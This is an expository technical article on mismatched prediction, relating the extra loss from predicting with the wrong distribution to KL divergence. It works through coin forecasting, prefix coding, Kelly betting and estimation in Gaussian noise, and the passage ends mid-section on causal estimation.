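# Mismatched prediction: what it costs to predict with the wrong distribution

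## Predictors, losses, regret and KL divergence

Mismatched prediction, studied in information theory, statistics and machine learning, is the use of a predictor that would be optimal for one probability distribution on data that follow another. For example, a forecaster might use coastal rain statistics to predict rain in an inland town, or a compression program tuned to English might be given French text. Nobody knows the exact distribution behind real data, so almost any predictor based on a probability model is mismatched to some degree. The extra loss from the mismatch usually equals, or has an upper limit set by, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

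### The prediction game

The game has n rounds. In each round the learner sees all the past outcomes and makes a prediction. Then the next outcome appears, and the learner incurs a loss, a number that depends on the prediction and the outcome. The learner's policy is its rule for turning past outcomes into the next prediction.

Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*, state the game in this form and assume very little about where the outcomes come from. A probability distribution P, the source, generates the whole sequence z₁, …, zₙ. The outcomes need not be independent or identically distributed, so a wet day may make the next more likely to be wet. However, the predictions must not influence the outcomes. This condition holds for weather but not for a market that moves in response to the forecaster's own trades.

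The choice of loss depends on what the prediction is for. The survey *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) gives the example of a weatherman who tells the public how confident he is by forecasting a 70% chance of rain, instead of committing to rain or no rain. There are several ways to score such a forecast.

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If it rains, the weatherman loses −ln 0.7, about 0.36 nats; if it stays dry, he loses −ln 0.3, about 1.20. Under 0-1 loss, or classification loss, he must commit to one outcome, here "rain", and he loses 0 if he is right and 1 if he is wrong. Squared loss is the square of the error when the forecast is treated as an estimate of a number, here 1 for rain and 0 for dry.

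Suppose now that the true chance of rain was 40%. The last column below gives the expected loss of a forecaster who knew this.

| Loss | Prediction | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected loss | Expected loss with the true chance known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 70% | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.865 | 0.673 |
| 0-1 loss | "rain" | 0 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Squared loss | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.330 | 0.240 |

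The wrong forecast increases the expected loss in every row. If the true chance had been 55%, it would have added about 0.05 nats to the expected log loss and about 0.02 to the expected squared loss, but nothing to the expected 0-1 loss, because "rain" would still have been the right announcement. An error in the probabilities increases the expected 0-1 loss only when it changes the decision.

The largest possible loss L is 1 for 0-1 loss and for squared loss on numbers between 0 and 1. Log loss has no upper bound, because a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens incurs infinite loss. Merhav and Feder stress that log loss is convenient for sequences. The probability of a whole sequence is a product of next-step probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the total log loss over n rounds is −ln Q(z₁, …, zₙ), where Q is the distribution over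 sequences that the forecasts jointly define.

### The mismatched predictor and its regret

Let Q be the distribution over whole sequences that the learner assumes. The mismatched predictor is the policy that, in every round, picks the prediction with the smallest expected loss under Q given the past:

b_t = the prediction b that minimises E_Q[ loss(b, Z_t) | z₁, …, z_{t−1} ].

The predictor chooses the forecast that minimizes expected loss under Q. Under log loss, this is Q's conditional distribution for the next outcome. Under 0-1 loss it is the most probable outcome under Q, and under squared loss it is Q's conditional mean. Although Q is fixed, the forecast can change with past outcomes, but only through Q's conditional probabilities. For example, if Q describes weather that tends to persist, the predictor gives rain a higher probability after a wet day than after a dry one.

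Frey and colleagues show that with finitely many possible outcomes, every deterministic policy is a mismatched predictor for some Q, under both log loss and 0-1 loss. For log loss, Q's conditional probabilities are the policy's forecasts. For 0-1 loss, Q can be any distribution that always gives the largest conditional probability to the policy's guess. Many Q's do this, since a 51% and a 99% chance of rain both lead to the guess "rain". A distance between P and Q therefore cannot in general equal the regret of a policy under 0-1 loss, and at best can bound it.

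The natural yardstick is a predictor that knows P. It makes the same calculation with P in place of Q; call its predictions b*_t. The learner's regret is the difference in total loss,

Δₙ = Σ_t [ loss(b_t, z_t) − loss(b*_t, z_t) ],

and dividing by n gives the regret per round. Regret is a fairer measure than loss because some sources are simply noisy. Anyone who guesses a fair coin is wrong half the time, and has no regret.

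Regret can be negative in a single run. On the day with a 40% chance of rain, the weatherman said 70% and his better-informed colleague said 40%. If it rains, the weatherman loses 0.357 nats and his colleague loses 0.916. If it stays dry, the weatherman loses 0.693 nats more than his colleague. Averaged with the true weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the weatherman's loss is 0.192 nats higher. Expected regret is never negative, because b*_t has the smallest expected loss under P after every possible past. Minimising the expected loss in each round also minimises the expected total, because predictions don't affect later outcomes.

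### Two measures of distance

When the possible outcomes are finite in number, the KL divergence from P to Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ_z P(z) ln( P(z) / Q(z) ),

the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Outcomes with P(z) = 0 contribute nothing. If Q gives probability zero to something that can happen under P, the divergence is infinite. For continuous outcomes an integral over densities takes the place of the sum.

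Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event.

Take a fair coin as P and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time as Q. The only events that matter are "heads" and "tails", and on each of them the coins differ by 0.3, so the total variation distance is 0.3. The divergence is

D(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 nats.

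With the roles exchanged, D(Q‖P) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 nats. The divergence is therefore not symmetric, so it is not strictly a distance. A more extreme pair shows why the order matters. Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin with two heads. Someone who assumes Q but tosses the fair coin will eventually see a tail, which has probability zero under Q, so D(P‖Q) is infinite. Someone who assumes P but tosses the two-headed coin sees only heads. A growing run of heads is increasingly surprising under P but never impossible, and D(Q‖P) is only ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The total variation distance is 0.5 in either direction.

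In the fair-coin calculation one term was negative, so it is worth checking that the sum never is. The proof needs only the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, which holds for all positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the outcomes with P(z) > 0,

−D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) ln( Q(z)/P(z) ) ≤ Σ P(z) ( Q(z)/P(z) − 1 ) = Σ Q(z) − 1 ≤ 0.

Hence D(P‖Q) ≥ 0. Equality requires Q(z) = P(z) for every outcome z with P(z) > 0. These probabilities sum to 1, so Q gives every other outcome probability zero. The divergence is therefore zero only when Q = P.

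The weatherman's 0.192 nats is the KL divergence from a 40% chance of rain to a 70% chance. Under log loss, the expected regret always equals the KL divergence, which in data compression is the average extra code length. For bounded losses, total variation is the more direct measure. Pinsker's inequality relates the two measures: total variation is at most √(D(P‖Q)/2).

### From one step to a whole sequence

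P and Q are distributions over whole sequences, but the learner forecasts one step at a time. The KL divergence is useful here because the divergence between the sequence distributions equals the sum of the expected divergences at each step.

In an example with two coin tosses, the first coin is fair under P. If it lands heads, the second coin lands heads with probability 0.8; if it lands tails, the second coin is also fair. The learner's Q gives heads a probability of 0.8 on the first toss and 0.5 on the second, regardless of the first result.

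The first forecast has a divergence of 0.223 nats, as for the two coins above. The divergence of the second forecast depends on the first outcome. After heads, the true probability is 0.8 and the forecast is 0.5, so the divergence is 0.193. After tails, the forecast is correct and the divergence is zero. Under P, the first outcome is heads half the time, so the expected divergence of the second forecast is 0.5 × 0.193 = 0.096. The total for the two forecasts is 0.320 nats (0.3195 before rounding).

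The whole sequences give the same answer:

| Sequence | P | Q | P ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| heads, tails | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.139 |
| tails, heads | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.229 |
| tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.229 |

The last column again sums to 0.320. The agreement is no accident of the numbers. Both P and Q factor into a first-step probability times a conditional second-step probability, so the logarithm of their ratio splits into a term for each step, and so does its average. For n rounds the same argument gives the chain rule:

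D(P‖Q) = Σ_t E_P[ D( P(next outcome | past) ‖ Q(next outcome | past) ) ].

The expectation is taken under P, so a terrible forecast after a particular history adds little to it if the source rarely produces that history, however probable the history is under Q.

Total variation does not add up in this way. In the example, the one-step distances are 0.3 for the first toss and an average of 0.15 for the second, which sum to 0.45, but the distance between the two distributions over pairs is only 0.3. The difference grows with longer sequences. For a hundred tosses of a fair coin, predicted as if it were the 80% coin, the KL divergence is 22.3 nats, while total variation can never exceed 1.

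### Regret against a family

Much of the literature uses the word regret for something else. There the learner has a family Θ of candidate distributions, and its competitor is the best member of that family, which may or may not be the source. Feder and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, show how this quantity relates to regret against the predictor that knows P. Under log loss, the expected regret against the best member is

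D(P‖Q) − min over θ of D(P‖P_θ).

The subtracted term is the expected excess loss of the family's best member relative to predicting with P. This member is the KL projection of P onto the family. If the source belongs to the family, the term is zero and the two notions of regret are equal in expectation.

If the source lies outside the family, regret against the family can be very different from excess loss relative to the source. Suppose the source is a fair coin and the family contains only two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. The 0.6 coin is closer to the source, with a divergence of 0.0204 nats per toss. A learner who always forecasts 0.6 has no regret against the family, however many tosses there are, but on average loses about 20 nats more per thousand tosses than someone who knows the coin is fair. A learner who forecasts 0.5 has negative regret against the family. A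 guarantee of small regret is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which competitor the regret is measured against.

A great advantage of comparing a predictor with a family is that the comparison still works when no source generates the data. In what Merhav and Feder call the deterministic setting, the outcomes are an arbitrary fixed sequence. For any such sequence, some predictor gets every outcome right, so a comparison with the best of all conceivable predictors would be meaningless, and the competitors have to come from a limited class. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, place the settings on one scale by distinguishing the family Θ from a set Φ, containing Θ, of distributions that might generate the data. Misspecified problems lie between two extremes. If Φ equals Θ, the problem is well specified. If Φ contains every distribution, the worst case is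 the same as for arbitrary sequences.

### Where the problem comes from

The information-theoretic study of prediction began in 1951 with Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. Shannon had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage of ordinary English prose letter by letter, and gave the correct letter after each mistake. The subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Shannon pointed out that an identical twin, who would make the same guesses, could reconstruct the passage from the mistakes alone. A good predictor can therefore be used to compress text.

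In a further experiment, the subject guessed each letter until they got it right, and Shannon used the number of guesses to bound the entropy of English, the average information per letter. With about a hundred letters of context, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits, compared with 4.76 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. The subject's predictions were mismatched, because a reader's sense of English only approximates its real statistics. The upper bound holds no matter how poor the guesses are. Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal predictor, and used rough calculations to argue that it also held for human subjects.

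Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who receives advance word of results over a noisy channel and reinvests his winnings. When the track takes no cut, his capital grows fastest if he divides it among the outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities given what he has received, whatever the posted odds. At fair odds, the maximum growth rate equals the rate at which the channel transmits information.

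Both Shannon and Kelly worked with probabilities that someone could in principle know. Researchers in universal coding dropped that assumption and looked for codes that compress well for every source in a class. Merhav and Feder trace this work to Fittingoff and Davisson and then to Ziv, Lempel, Rissanen and others. Choosing a code amounts to choosing Q, so this was also a prediction problem, and Merhav and Feder's 1998 survey treated it as one. Frey and colleagues describe mismatched prediction as the "stepping stone" in that survey's argument. Merhav and Feder first used D(P‖Q) to bound the extra loss from predicting with a given Q when the source is P. They then looked for a single Q with a small divergence from every candidate source. Moving Q closer to one candidate may move it away from another, so Q has to be a compromise. They recommend a mixture, which is a weighted average of all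 the candidates.

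## Coding and betting on a coin with the wrong probabilities

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 and a forecaster assumes it is fair. Under log loss, the forecaster loses ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, on every toss. A forecaster who knows the true probability loses 0.357 nats on heads and 1.204 on tails, an average of 0.611. The wrong assumption therefore adds 0.082 nats to the average loss per toss, or about 82 nats over 1,000 tosses. This per-toss increase equals the KL divergence from the true coin to a fair one.

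### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is the expected log loss of a forecaster who uses Q on data from P. Multiplying and dividing by P(z) inside the logarithm splits it into two parts:

E_P[ −ln Q(Z) ] = Σ P(z) ln( 1/P(z) ) + Σ P(z) ln( P(z)/Q(z) ) = H(P) + D(P‖Q).

H(P) is the entropy of the source, the average loss of a forecaster who knows P. The remaining term, D(P‖Q), is the expected regret. The identity also holds when z is a whole sequence of tosses, including when Q's forecasts change as the outcomes come in. For a sequence, the chain rule splits the divergence into one term per step.

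In practice, the entropy and the divergence are hard to separate. A forecaster's average log loss over a long record estimates the cross-entropy, but the record alone doesn't show how much of that loss was unavoidable. Comparing two forecasters on the same data is easier. The entropy is the same for both, so the difference between their average losses estimates the difference between their divergences from P.

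### Extra bits in a code

A prefix code gives every outcome a string of 0s and 1s, its codeword, such that no codeword is the beginning of another. A decoder can then tell where each codeword ends. The codeword lengths ℓ(z) satisfy the Kraft inequality, Σ 2^(−ℓ(z)) ≤ 1. A one-bit codeword adds 1/2 to this sum, and a two-bit codeword adds 1/4. When the sum equals 1, the numbers 2^(−ℓ(z)) form a probability distribution Q, and the code is optimal for Q. Anyone who picks such a code is therefore assuming Q, knowingly or not.

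Cover and Thomas (2006), in *Elements of Information Theory*, set an exercise in which all the numbers come out even:

| Symbol | P | Code fitted to P | Q | Code fitted to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 10 | 1/8 | 100 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 110 | 1/8 | 101 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1110 | 1/8 | 110 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1111 | 1/8 | 111 |

When the symbols come from P, the code fitted to P uses an average of 1.875 bits per symbol, which is the entropy of P. The code fitted to Q uses an average of 2 bits. It uses one more bit than the first code for symbol 2 and one fewer for each of symbols 4 and 5. The average difference, 1/8 of a bit per symbol, is D(P‖Q).

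Here every probability is a power of 1/2. For the 0.7 coin, the ideal length for heads is log₂(1/0.7), or 0.515 bits, and no codeword has that length. The Shannon code rounds each ideal length log₂(1/Q(z)) up to a whole number. Rounding up adds less than one bit to any codeword, so it adds less than one bit to the average. This gives what Cover and Thomas call the wrong-code theorem, with everything in bits:

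H(P) + D(P‖Q) ≤ expected length < H(P) + D(P‖Q) + 1.

For single tosses, an overhead of up to one bit can be much larger than the divergence. Any code for one toss needs at least one bit, so knowing that the coin is biased does not help. It starts to help when the coder encodes tosses in pairs. With codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 for heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails, the average is 1.81 bits per pair, or 0.905 per toss. The entropy is 0.881 bits per toss, and a coder who assumes a fair coin uses 1 bit per toss however long the blocks are. Coding in pairs therefore saves 0.095 of the 0.119 bits (0.082 nats) per toss that the wrong assumption adds. For blocks of n tosses, the theorem limits the overhead to one bit per block, or 1/n of a bit per toss. Arithmetic coding, which Merhav and Feder mention, can get arbitrarily close to the ideal length while encoding the outcomes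 one after another.

### Lost growth in betting

Kelly's gambler divides all his capital among the outcomes before every race and reinvests whatever he gets back. If he stakes the fraction b(z) on outcome z, and z pays o(z) for every unit staked, his capital changes by the factor b(z)o(z) when z occurs. Its expected logarithm is

E_P[ ln b(Z)o(Z) ] = Σ P(z) ln o(z) − H(P) − D(P‖b).

The stakes enter only the last term, so Kelly's gambler can ignore the odds and stake b = P. Staking according to Q instead lowers growth by D(P‖Q) per round. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, stress that this difference stays the same when the bookmaker changes the odds.

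Whether the gambler makes money, however, does depend on the odds. Suppose the track takes no cut, so the odds are o(z) = 1/R(z) for some distribution R, which we can read as the bookmaker's forecast. The growth rate is then D(P‖R) − D(P‖Q), so the gambler gains only if his distribution Q is closer to the truth P than R is, as measured by KL divergence.

For the 0.7 coin at even odds, three gamblers fare as follows in 100 tosses with 70 heads:

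| Assumed chance of heads | Factor on heads | Factor on tails | Expected growth per toss (nats) | Capital after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | unchanged |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.082 | about 3,700 times |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.071 | about 1/1,260 |

The last gambler is ruined even though he is right that the coin favours heads and bets on heads at better than fair odds. His expected capital grows by 32% a toss, compared with 16% for the gambler who knows the coin's probabilities, but that expectation comes from rare runs with far more than 70 heads. Kelly made the same point with a gambler who stakes everything on the more likely outcome on every toss. This maximises his expected capital, but he goes broke with probability one if he keeps playing. A gambler who stakes in proportion to the true probabilities will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone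 who uses other fixed proportions, and stay ahead.

Kelly chose the logarithm because logarithms of successive factors add up, so the law of large numbers applies to them, not because it describes how the gambler feels about money. The argument fails without reinvestment, as in Kelly's example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his past winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

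In practice gamblers protect themselves by betting less than their beliefs imply. *Who has the best probabilities?*, a 2025 paper on luck and skill in prediction tournaments, warns that the expected gain falls quickly for anyone who overestimates his edge. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model, staked only a fraction of what Kelly's rule prescribed. Betting less also helps the gambler who assumes the coin has a 0.9 probability of heads. He stakes 90% of his capital on heads and 10% on tails, a net bet of 80%. Halving the net bet to 40% is equivalent to staking 70% on heads and 30% on tails, which happens to match the coin's true probabilities. When the bookmaker takes no cut, holding back cash always has the same effect as moving the gambler's Q towards the bookmaker's R.

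When the track takes a cut, keeping some cash is better than placing bets that cancel out, and staking everything in proportion to the probabilities is no longer optimal. A bettor whose probabilities are only slightly more accurate than the odds may also fail to make a profit. Grady and colleagues had language models bet through a simulated season of English Premier League football against real bookmakers' odds, which included a margin of about 5.3%. Every model tested, all from early 2026 or before, lost money on average over five runs, and the best lost 8%.

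### Why direction matters

If the coin is fair and the forecaster assumes a 0.99 chance of heads, the cost is 1.61 nats a toss. If the coin has a 0.99 chance of heads and the forecaster assumes that it is fair, the cost is only 0.64. The same two coins are involved, and even the same two logarithms:

D(fair‖0.99) = 0.5 × 3.91 − 0.5 × 0.68 = 1.61

D(0.99‖fair) = 0.99 × 0.68 − 0.01 × 3.91 = 0.64

On tails, a forecast of 0.99 for heads loses 3.91 nats more than a forecast of 0.5, and on heads it loses 0.68 nats less. Only the weights on these differences change between the two lines, because the source determines how often each outcome occurs. A fair coin lands tails half the time, while the 0.99 coin lands tails once in a hundred tosses on average.

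The loss from overconfidence has no upper limit. On a fair coin, a forecast of 0.999 loses an average of 2.76 nats a toss relative to the true probability, and a forecast of 0.9999 loses 3.91, so each additional 9 adds about 1.15. A forecaster who always says 0.5 never loses more than 0.693 nats a toss, on average, to someone who knows the coin's bias. Overconfidence and underconfidence differ less when the errors are smaller. For the 0.7 coin, assuming 0.9 loses 0.154 nats and assuming 0.5 loses 0.082, though both are off by 0.2. Close to the truth, the difference almost disappears, and the loss is roughly the squared error divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the true chance of heads. Assuming 0.6 for the 0.7 coin loses 0.022 nats, about a quarter of the loss from assuming 0.5.

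The smaller number is also the growth rate the overconfident gambler expects. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026) gives a general result for investors. A portfolio that is optimal under the wrong distribution falls short of the best one by the divergence from the true distribution to the wrong one. Judged by the wrong distribution, it appears to beat the best one by the reverse divergence. Someone who bets on a fair coin at even odds and believes heads has a 0.99 chance therefore expects his capital to grow by 0.64 nats a toss, but on average it shrinks by 1.61. After one head and one tail, in either order, he has 4% of his money left.

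### Probability zero

The most overconfident forecast gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen, and its expected loss is infinite. A code built from this forecast has no codeword for the outcome, so the encoder can't send it. A gambler who bets according to the forecast puts nothing on the outcome and loses everything when it happens.

The expected loss can be infinite even when most tosses go well. Suppose a forecaster mistakes the 0.99 coin for a two-headed one. This forecaster loses nothing on about 99 tosses out of 100, while someone who knows the coin's true probabilities loses a little on each. But a single tail makes the loss infinite, and the chance of at least one tail is 63% in 100 tosses and above 99.99% in 1,000. For this reason, the gambler bets something on every outcome in the version of Kelly's scheme presented in *A resource theory of gambling* (2025).

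Such insurance is cheap. With m possible outcomes, replace Q by

Q′(z) = (1 − ε) Q(z) + ε/m.

Q′ is never smaller than (1 − ε)Q, so its loss on any outcome exceeds Q's by at most −ln(1 − ε), or about ε. Q′ is also never smaller than ε/m, so its loss on any outcome is at most ln(m/ε). For a coin and ε = 0.01, the extra loss is at most about 0.01 nats per toss, and the loss on a single toss is at most 5.3 nats. The forecaster who believed the coin had two heads now gives heads a probability of 0.995. If the coin does have two heads, the total loss over 1,000 tosses is about 5 nats. If it lands heads with probability 0.99, the expected regret over 1,000 tosses drops from infinity to about 2 nats.

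If the coin is fair, however, the new forecast still incurs a penalty of 1.96 nats per toss, so the reserve makes the penalty finite but the forecast is still poor. Tammet and colleagues keep every forecast in their betting experiments between one in a million and one minus one in a million. This limit adds a negligible penalty when an extreme forecast is right, but a single wrong one can still lose 13.8 nats.

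### A fixed error costs the same every time

When the tosses are independent and the forecast never changes, each toss adds the same divergence d, so the expected regret after n tosses is n × d. Even a small d adds up to a large regret over enough tosses. Assuming 0.69 for the 0.7 coin gives an expected regret of about a quarter of a nat after 1,000 tosses and 235 nats after a million.

Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so later forecasts cannot make up for the expected losses of earlier ones. The total can grow more slowly than n only if the forecasts get closer to the true probabilities on average. A forecaster who does not know the bias in advance must therefore learn it from the tosses so far. But using past tosses can also make forecasts worse, as when a believer in the gambler's fallacy lowers the forecast for heads after every run of heads.

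In any single run, the regret under log loss from predicting with Q instead of P is ln( P(z₁, …, zₙ)/Q(z₁, …, zₙ) ). This is also the log-likelihood ratio, which measures the weight of the evidence for P against Q. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, a forecaster who assumed a fair coin has lost 82 nats more than one who assumed a 0.7 probability of heads, and the observed sequence is e⁸² times as probable under the 0.7 coin as under the fair one. A forecaster who keeps Q fixed incurs this regret without using the evidence to improve later predictions.

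### What log loss charges for

Forecasters minimize their expected log loss by giving the true probability, but this isn't true of every reasonable-looking loss. Suppose the forecaster of the 0.7 coin is scored by the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. A forecast of 0.7 then has an expected loss of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Squared loss does reward honesty, but it penalizes large errors less than log loss does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of 0.99 for something that fails to happen, where the squared loss is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. The difference widens as the forecast approaches certainty.

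Log loss also penalizes errors that change nobody's decision. Suppose an owner will lose 1 if the coin lands heads and can insure against this for a premium c. Insurance is worth buying when the chance of heads is above c. If the true chance is 0.7 but the owner assumes 0.5, he decides wrongly only when the premium is between 0.5 and 0.7. He then goes without insurance he should have bought, which raises his expected loss by 0.7 − c. At a premium of 0.3 or 0.8 he makes the right decision anyway, but his expected log loss is still 0.082 nats higher than it would be with the true probability.

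The reason is that log loss adds up the costs for all possible premiums at once, giving the premium c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)). For the coin, the sum takes one line:

∫ from 0.5 to 0.7 of (0.7 − c) / (c(1 − c)) dc = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082.

Replacing the weight 1/(c(1 − c)) with a constant 2 makes the same integral equal 0.04, the excess squared loss. The log-loss weight is 4 at a premium of 0.5 and about 101 at a premium of 0.01. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) concludes that log loss suits cases where one kind of error is much worse than the other, because decisions in those cases depend on probabilities near 0 or 1.

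A simulation by Tammet and colleagues shows how far the two ways of counting can diverge. Two models judged the same yes/no question from independent evidence, and each reported the correct probability given its evidence. The right way to combine the reports was to multiply their odds. Averaging the probabilities instead always led to the same answer when the rule was to say yes above one half. But it raised log loss by 0.089 bits a round, enough to leave a gambler after 100 rounds with 1/478 of the capital he could have had. Averaging also led to worse decisions when the threshold was different. When a precaution cost a fifth of the loss it prevented, averaging raised the avoidable expense from 0.165 to 0.182 a round.

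## Estimating a signal in Gaussian noise with the wrong prior

When the task is to recover a number from a reading blurred by Gaussian noise, the excess squared errors from assuming the wrong distribution, added up over all noise levels, equal exactly twice D(P‖Q). The excess error at any single noise level is not a KL divergence, which is usually the case under squared loss, as with the 0.7 coin.

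### A prior that is too wide

Let X be a number with distribution P. An observer does not see X itself, only the reading

Y = √γ·X + Z,

where Z is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Dividing the reading by √γ gives X plus noise of variance 1/γ, so a larger γ, the signal-to-noise ratio, means a more precise instrument. At γ = 0 the reading is pure noise.

The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the posterior mean, the average value of X given the reading Y. Computing it requires a prior, a distribution for X before the reading. If the true distribution is P but an observer uses the prior Q, he reports E_Q[X | Y] instead of E_P[X | Y]. He knows exactly how the instrument works and is wrong only about the distribution of X.

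Suppose that X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and the observer assumes N(0,4). He expects larger signals than there are, so he attributes too much of each reading to the signal. At γ = 1 he multiplies the reading by 0.8, when 0.5 would be best. In general he multiplies it by 4√γ/(1 + 4γ) instead of √γ/(1 + γ), and the expected squared errors are

- with the wrong prior: (1 + 16γ)/(1 + 4γ)²
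- with the right prior: 1/(1 + γ)

| γ | Error, right prior | Error, wrong prior | Excess error | Excess accumulated from 0 to γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 1.327 | 0.417 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.680 | 0.180 | 0.316 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.005 | 0.584 |
| 100 | 0.00990 | 0.00996 | 0.00006 | 0.631 |

At γ = 0 the wrong prior does no harm, because both priors lead to the guess 0. At high γ the reading is so precise that the prior hardly matters. In between, a more precise instrument can make the estimates worse. With the wrong prior, the error rises from 1 at γ = 0 to 1.33 at γ = 1/8. For any γ between 0 and 1/2, the observer would do better to ignore the reading and always guess 0.

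### Verdú's identity

Verdú (2010), in *Mismatched estimation and relative entropy*, proved that

∫ from 0 to ∞ of (excess squared error at γ) dγ = 2 D(P‖Q).

In the example, the excess accumulated up to γ is ln((1 + 4γ)/(1 + γ)) − 3γ/(1 + 4γ). As γ grows, this approaches ln 4 − 3/4, or about 0.636. The divergence from N(0,1) to N(0,4) is half this limit, 0.318 nats.

If instead the true variance is 4 and the observer assumes 1, the integral is 3 − ln 4, or about 1.614. A prior that is too narrow therefore produces more total excess error than one that is too wide, just as overconfidence about a coin increases the loss more than underconfidence. The difference comes mostly from precise readings. The two priors produce nearly the same excess error when γ is close to 0, but the narrow prior produces about four times as much when γ is large.

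The identity also holds up to a finite γ, where half the excess accumulated from 0 to γ equals the divergence between the true and assumed distributions of the reading at γ. *Pointwise Relations between Information and Estimation in Gaussian Noise* (Venkat and Weissman, 2011) starts from this version. In the example at γ = 1, the reading has variance 2, but the observer assumes variance 5. The divergence is 0.158 nats, half of the 0.316 in the table. This is also the average extra log loss from using the wrong distribution to forecast the reading.

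The chain rule explains why this works. Suppose the observer has a reading at γ and then receives a second, very faint one of the same X, with a tiny signal-to-noise ratio δ. Together they are worth one reading at γ + δ. Given the first reading, the faint one has a mean of √δ·E_P[X | Y] under the right prior and √δ·E_Q[X | Y] under the wrong one, and its variance is almost exactly 1 under both. The divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared difference between their means, so the faint reading adds

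(δ/2) · (E_P[X | Y] − E_Q[X | Y])²

to the divergence, averaged over Y. That average squared difference between the two estimates is exactly the excess squared error, because the error that remains under the right prior is uncorrelated with anything the observer can compute from the reading. The divergence therefore grows with γ at a rate equal to half the excess error at that γ. It starts at zero, when the reading is pure noise, and approaches D(P‖Q) as the reading comes to reveal X.

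Guo, Shamai and Verdú (2005), in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, had used small increments of this kind for an observer with the right prior. They showed that mutual information, which measures how much the observer learns about X from the reading, grows with γ at a rate equal to half the smallest achievable squared error.

### The error at one noise level

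A real instrument usually has one noise level, and the divergence does not determine the excess error at a single level. Suppose a second observer has the variance right but assumes a mean of 0.798 instead of 0. The excess error is then 0.636/(1 + γ)², which also integrates to 0.636, so this prior has the same divergence as N(0,4). But at γ = 0 the wrong mean adds 0.636 to the squared error, while the wrong variance adds nothing. At γ = 1 the wrong variance adds more, 0.180 compared with 0.159 for the wrong mean.

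D(P‖Q) alone cannot determine a squared error, because squared error depends on the units of X and the divergence does not. Measuring a temperature X in tenths of a degree instead of degrees multiplies every squared error by 100 and divides the corresponding γ by 100, so the integral stays the same.

The identity limits the excess accumulated up to γ to at most 2D(P‖Q), so the average excess over that range is at most 2D(P‖Q)/γ. For the observer who assumes N(0,4), the average excess between γ = 0 and γ = 10 is 0.058, just below the limit of 0.064, but the excess peaks at 0.46 near γ = 0.18.

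An infinite divergence is even less informative about a particular instrument. If X is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the observer assumes N(0,1), the divergence is infinite because a continuous prior gives zero probability to any exact value. Yet the observer's error is only 1/(1 + γ), which is less than 0.01 at γ = 100. A normal prior with the right mean and variance gives the best linear estimator, a property that Raginsky and Sason (2012) use in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding*. If instead X is N(0,1) and the observer is sure that it is −1 or 1, the divergence is again infinite, but the excess error approaches 0.40 as the instrument becomes more precise, because almost every estimate is then close to −1 or 1.

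Diffusion models do need an estimator that works at every noise level. They generate images or text by starting from noise and removing it in steps, using a neural network trained to estimate the clean data at many values of γ. Aharoni and Pfister (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models*, show that for data made of discrete symbols, half the network's total squared error, integrated over γ, equals the cross-entropy H(P) + D(P‖Q). This is exact only if the network's estimates at all noise levels are consistent with a single distribution Q. Training does not enforce that, so Aharoni and Pfister use the integral as a stand-in for the true cross-entropy. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) applies the identity to image generators that combine two denoisers, one that uses the prompt and one that ignores it. For images that fit the prompt, the second denoiser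 is a mismatched estimator, and its accumulated excess error measures how much the prompt narrows the distribution.

### Estimating from the past alone

In sequential prediction the noise level is fixed and the future is not available. Weissman (2010), in *The Relationship Between Causal and Noncausal Mismatched Estimation in Continuous-Time AWGN Channels*, treated a signal X_t that can change over time. The observer receives a continuous noisy record,

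dY_t = X_t dt + dW_t,

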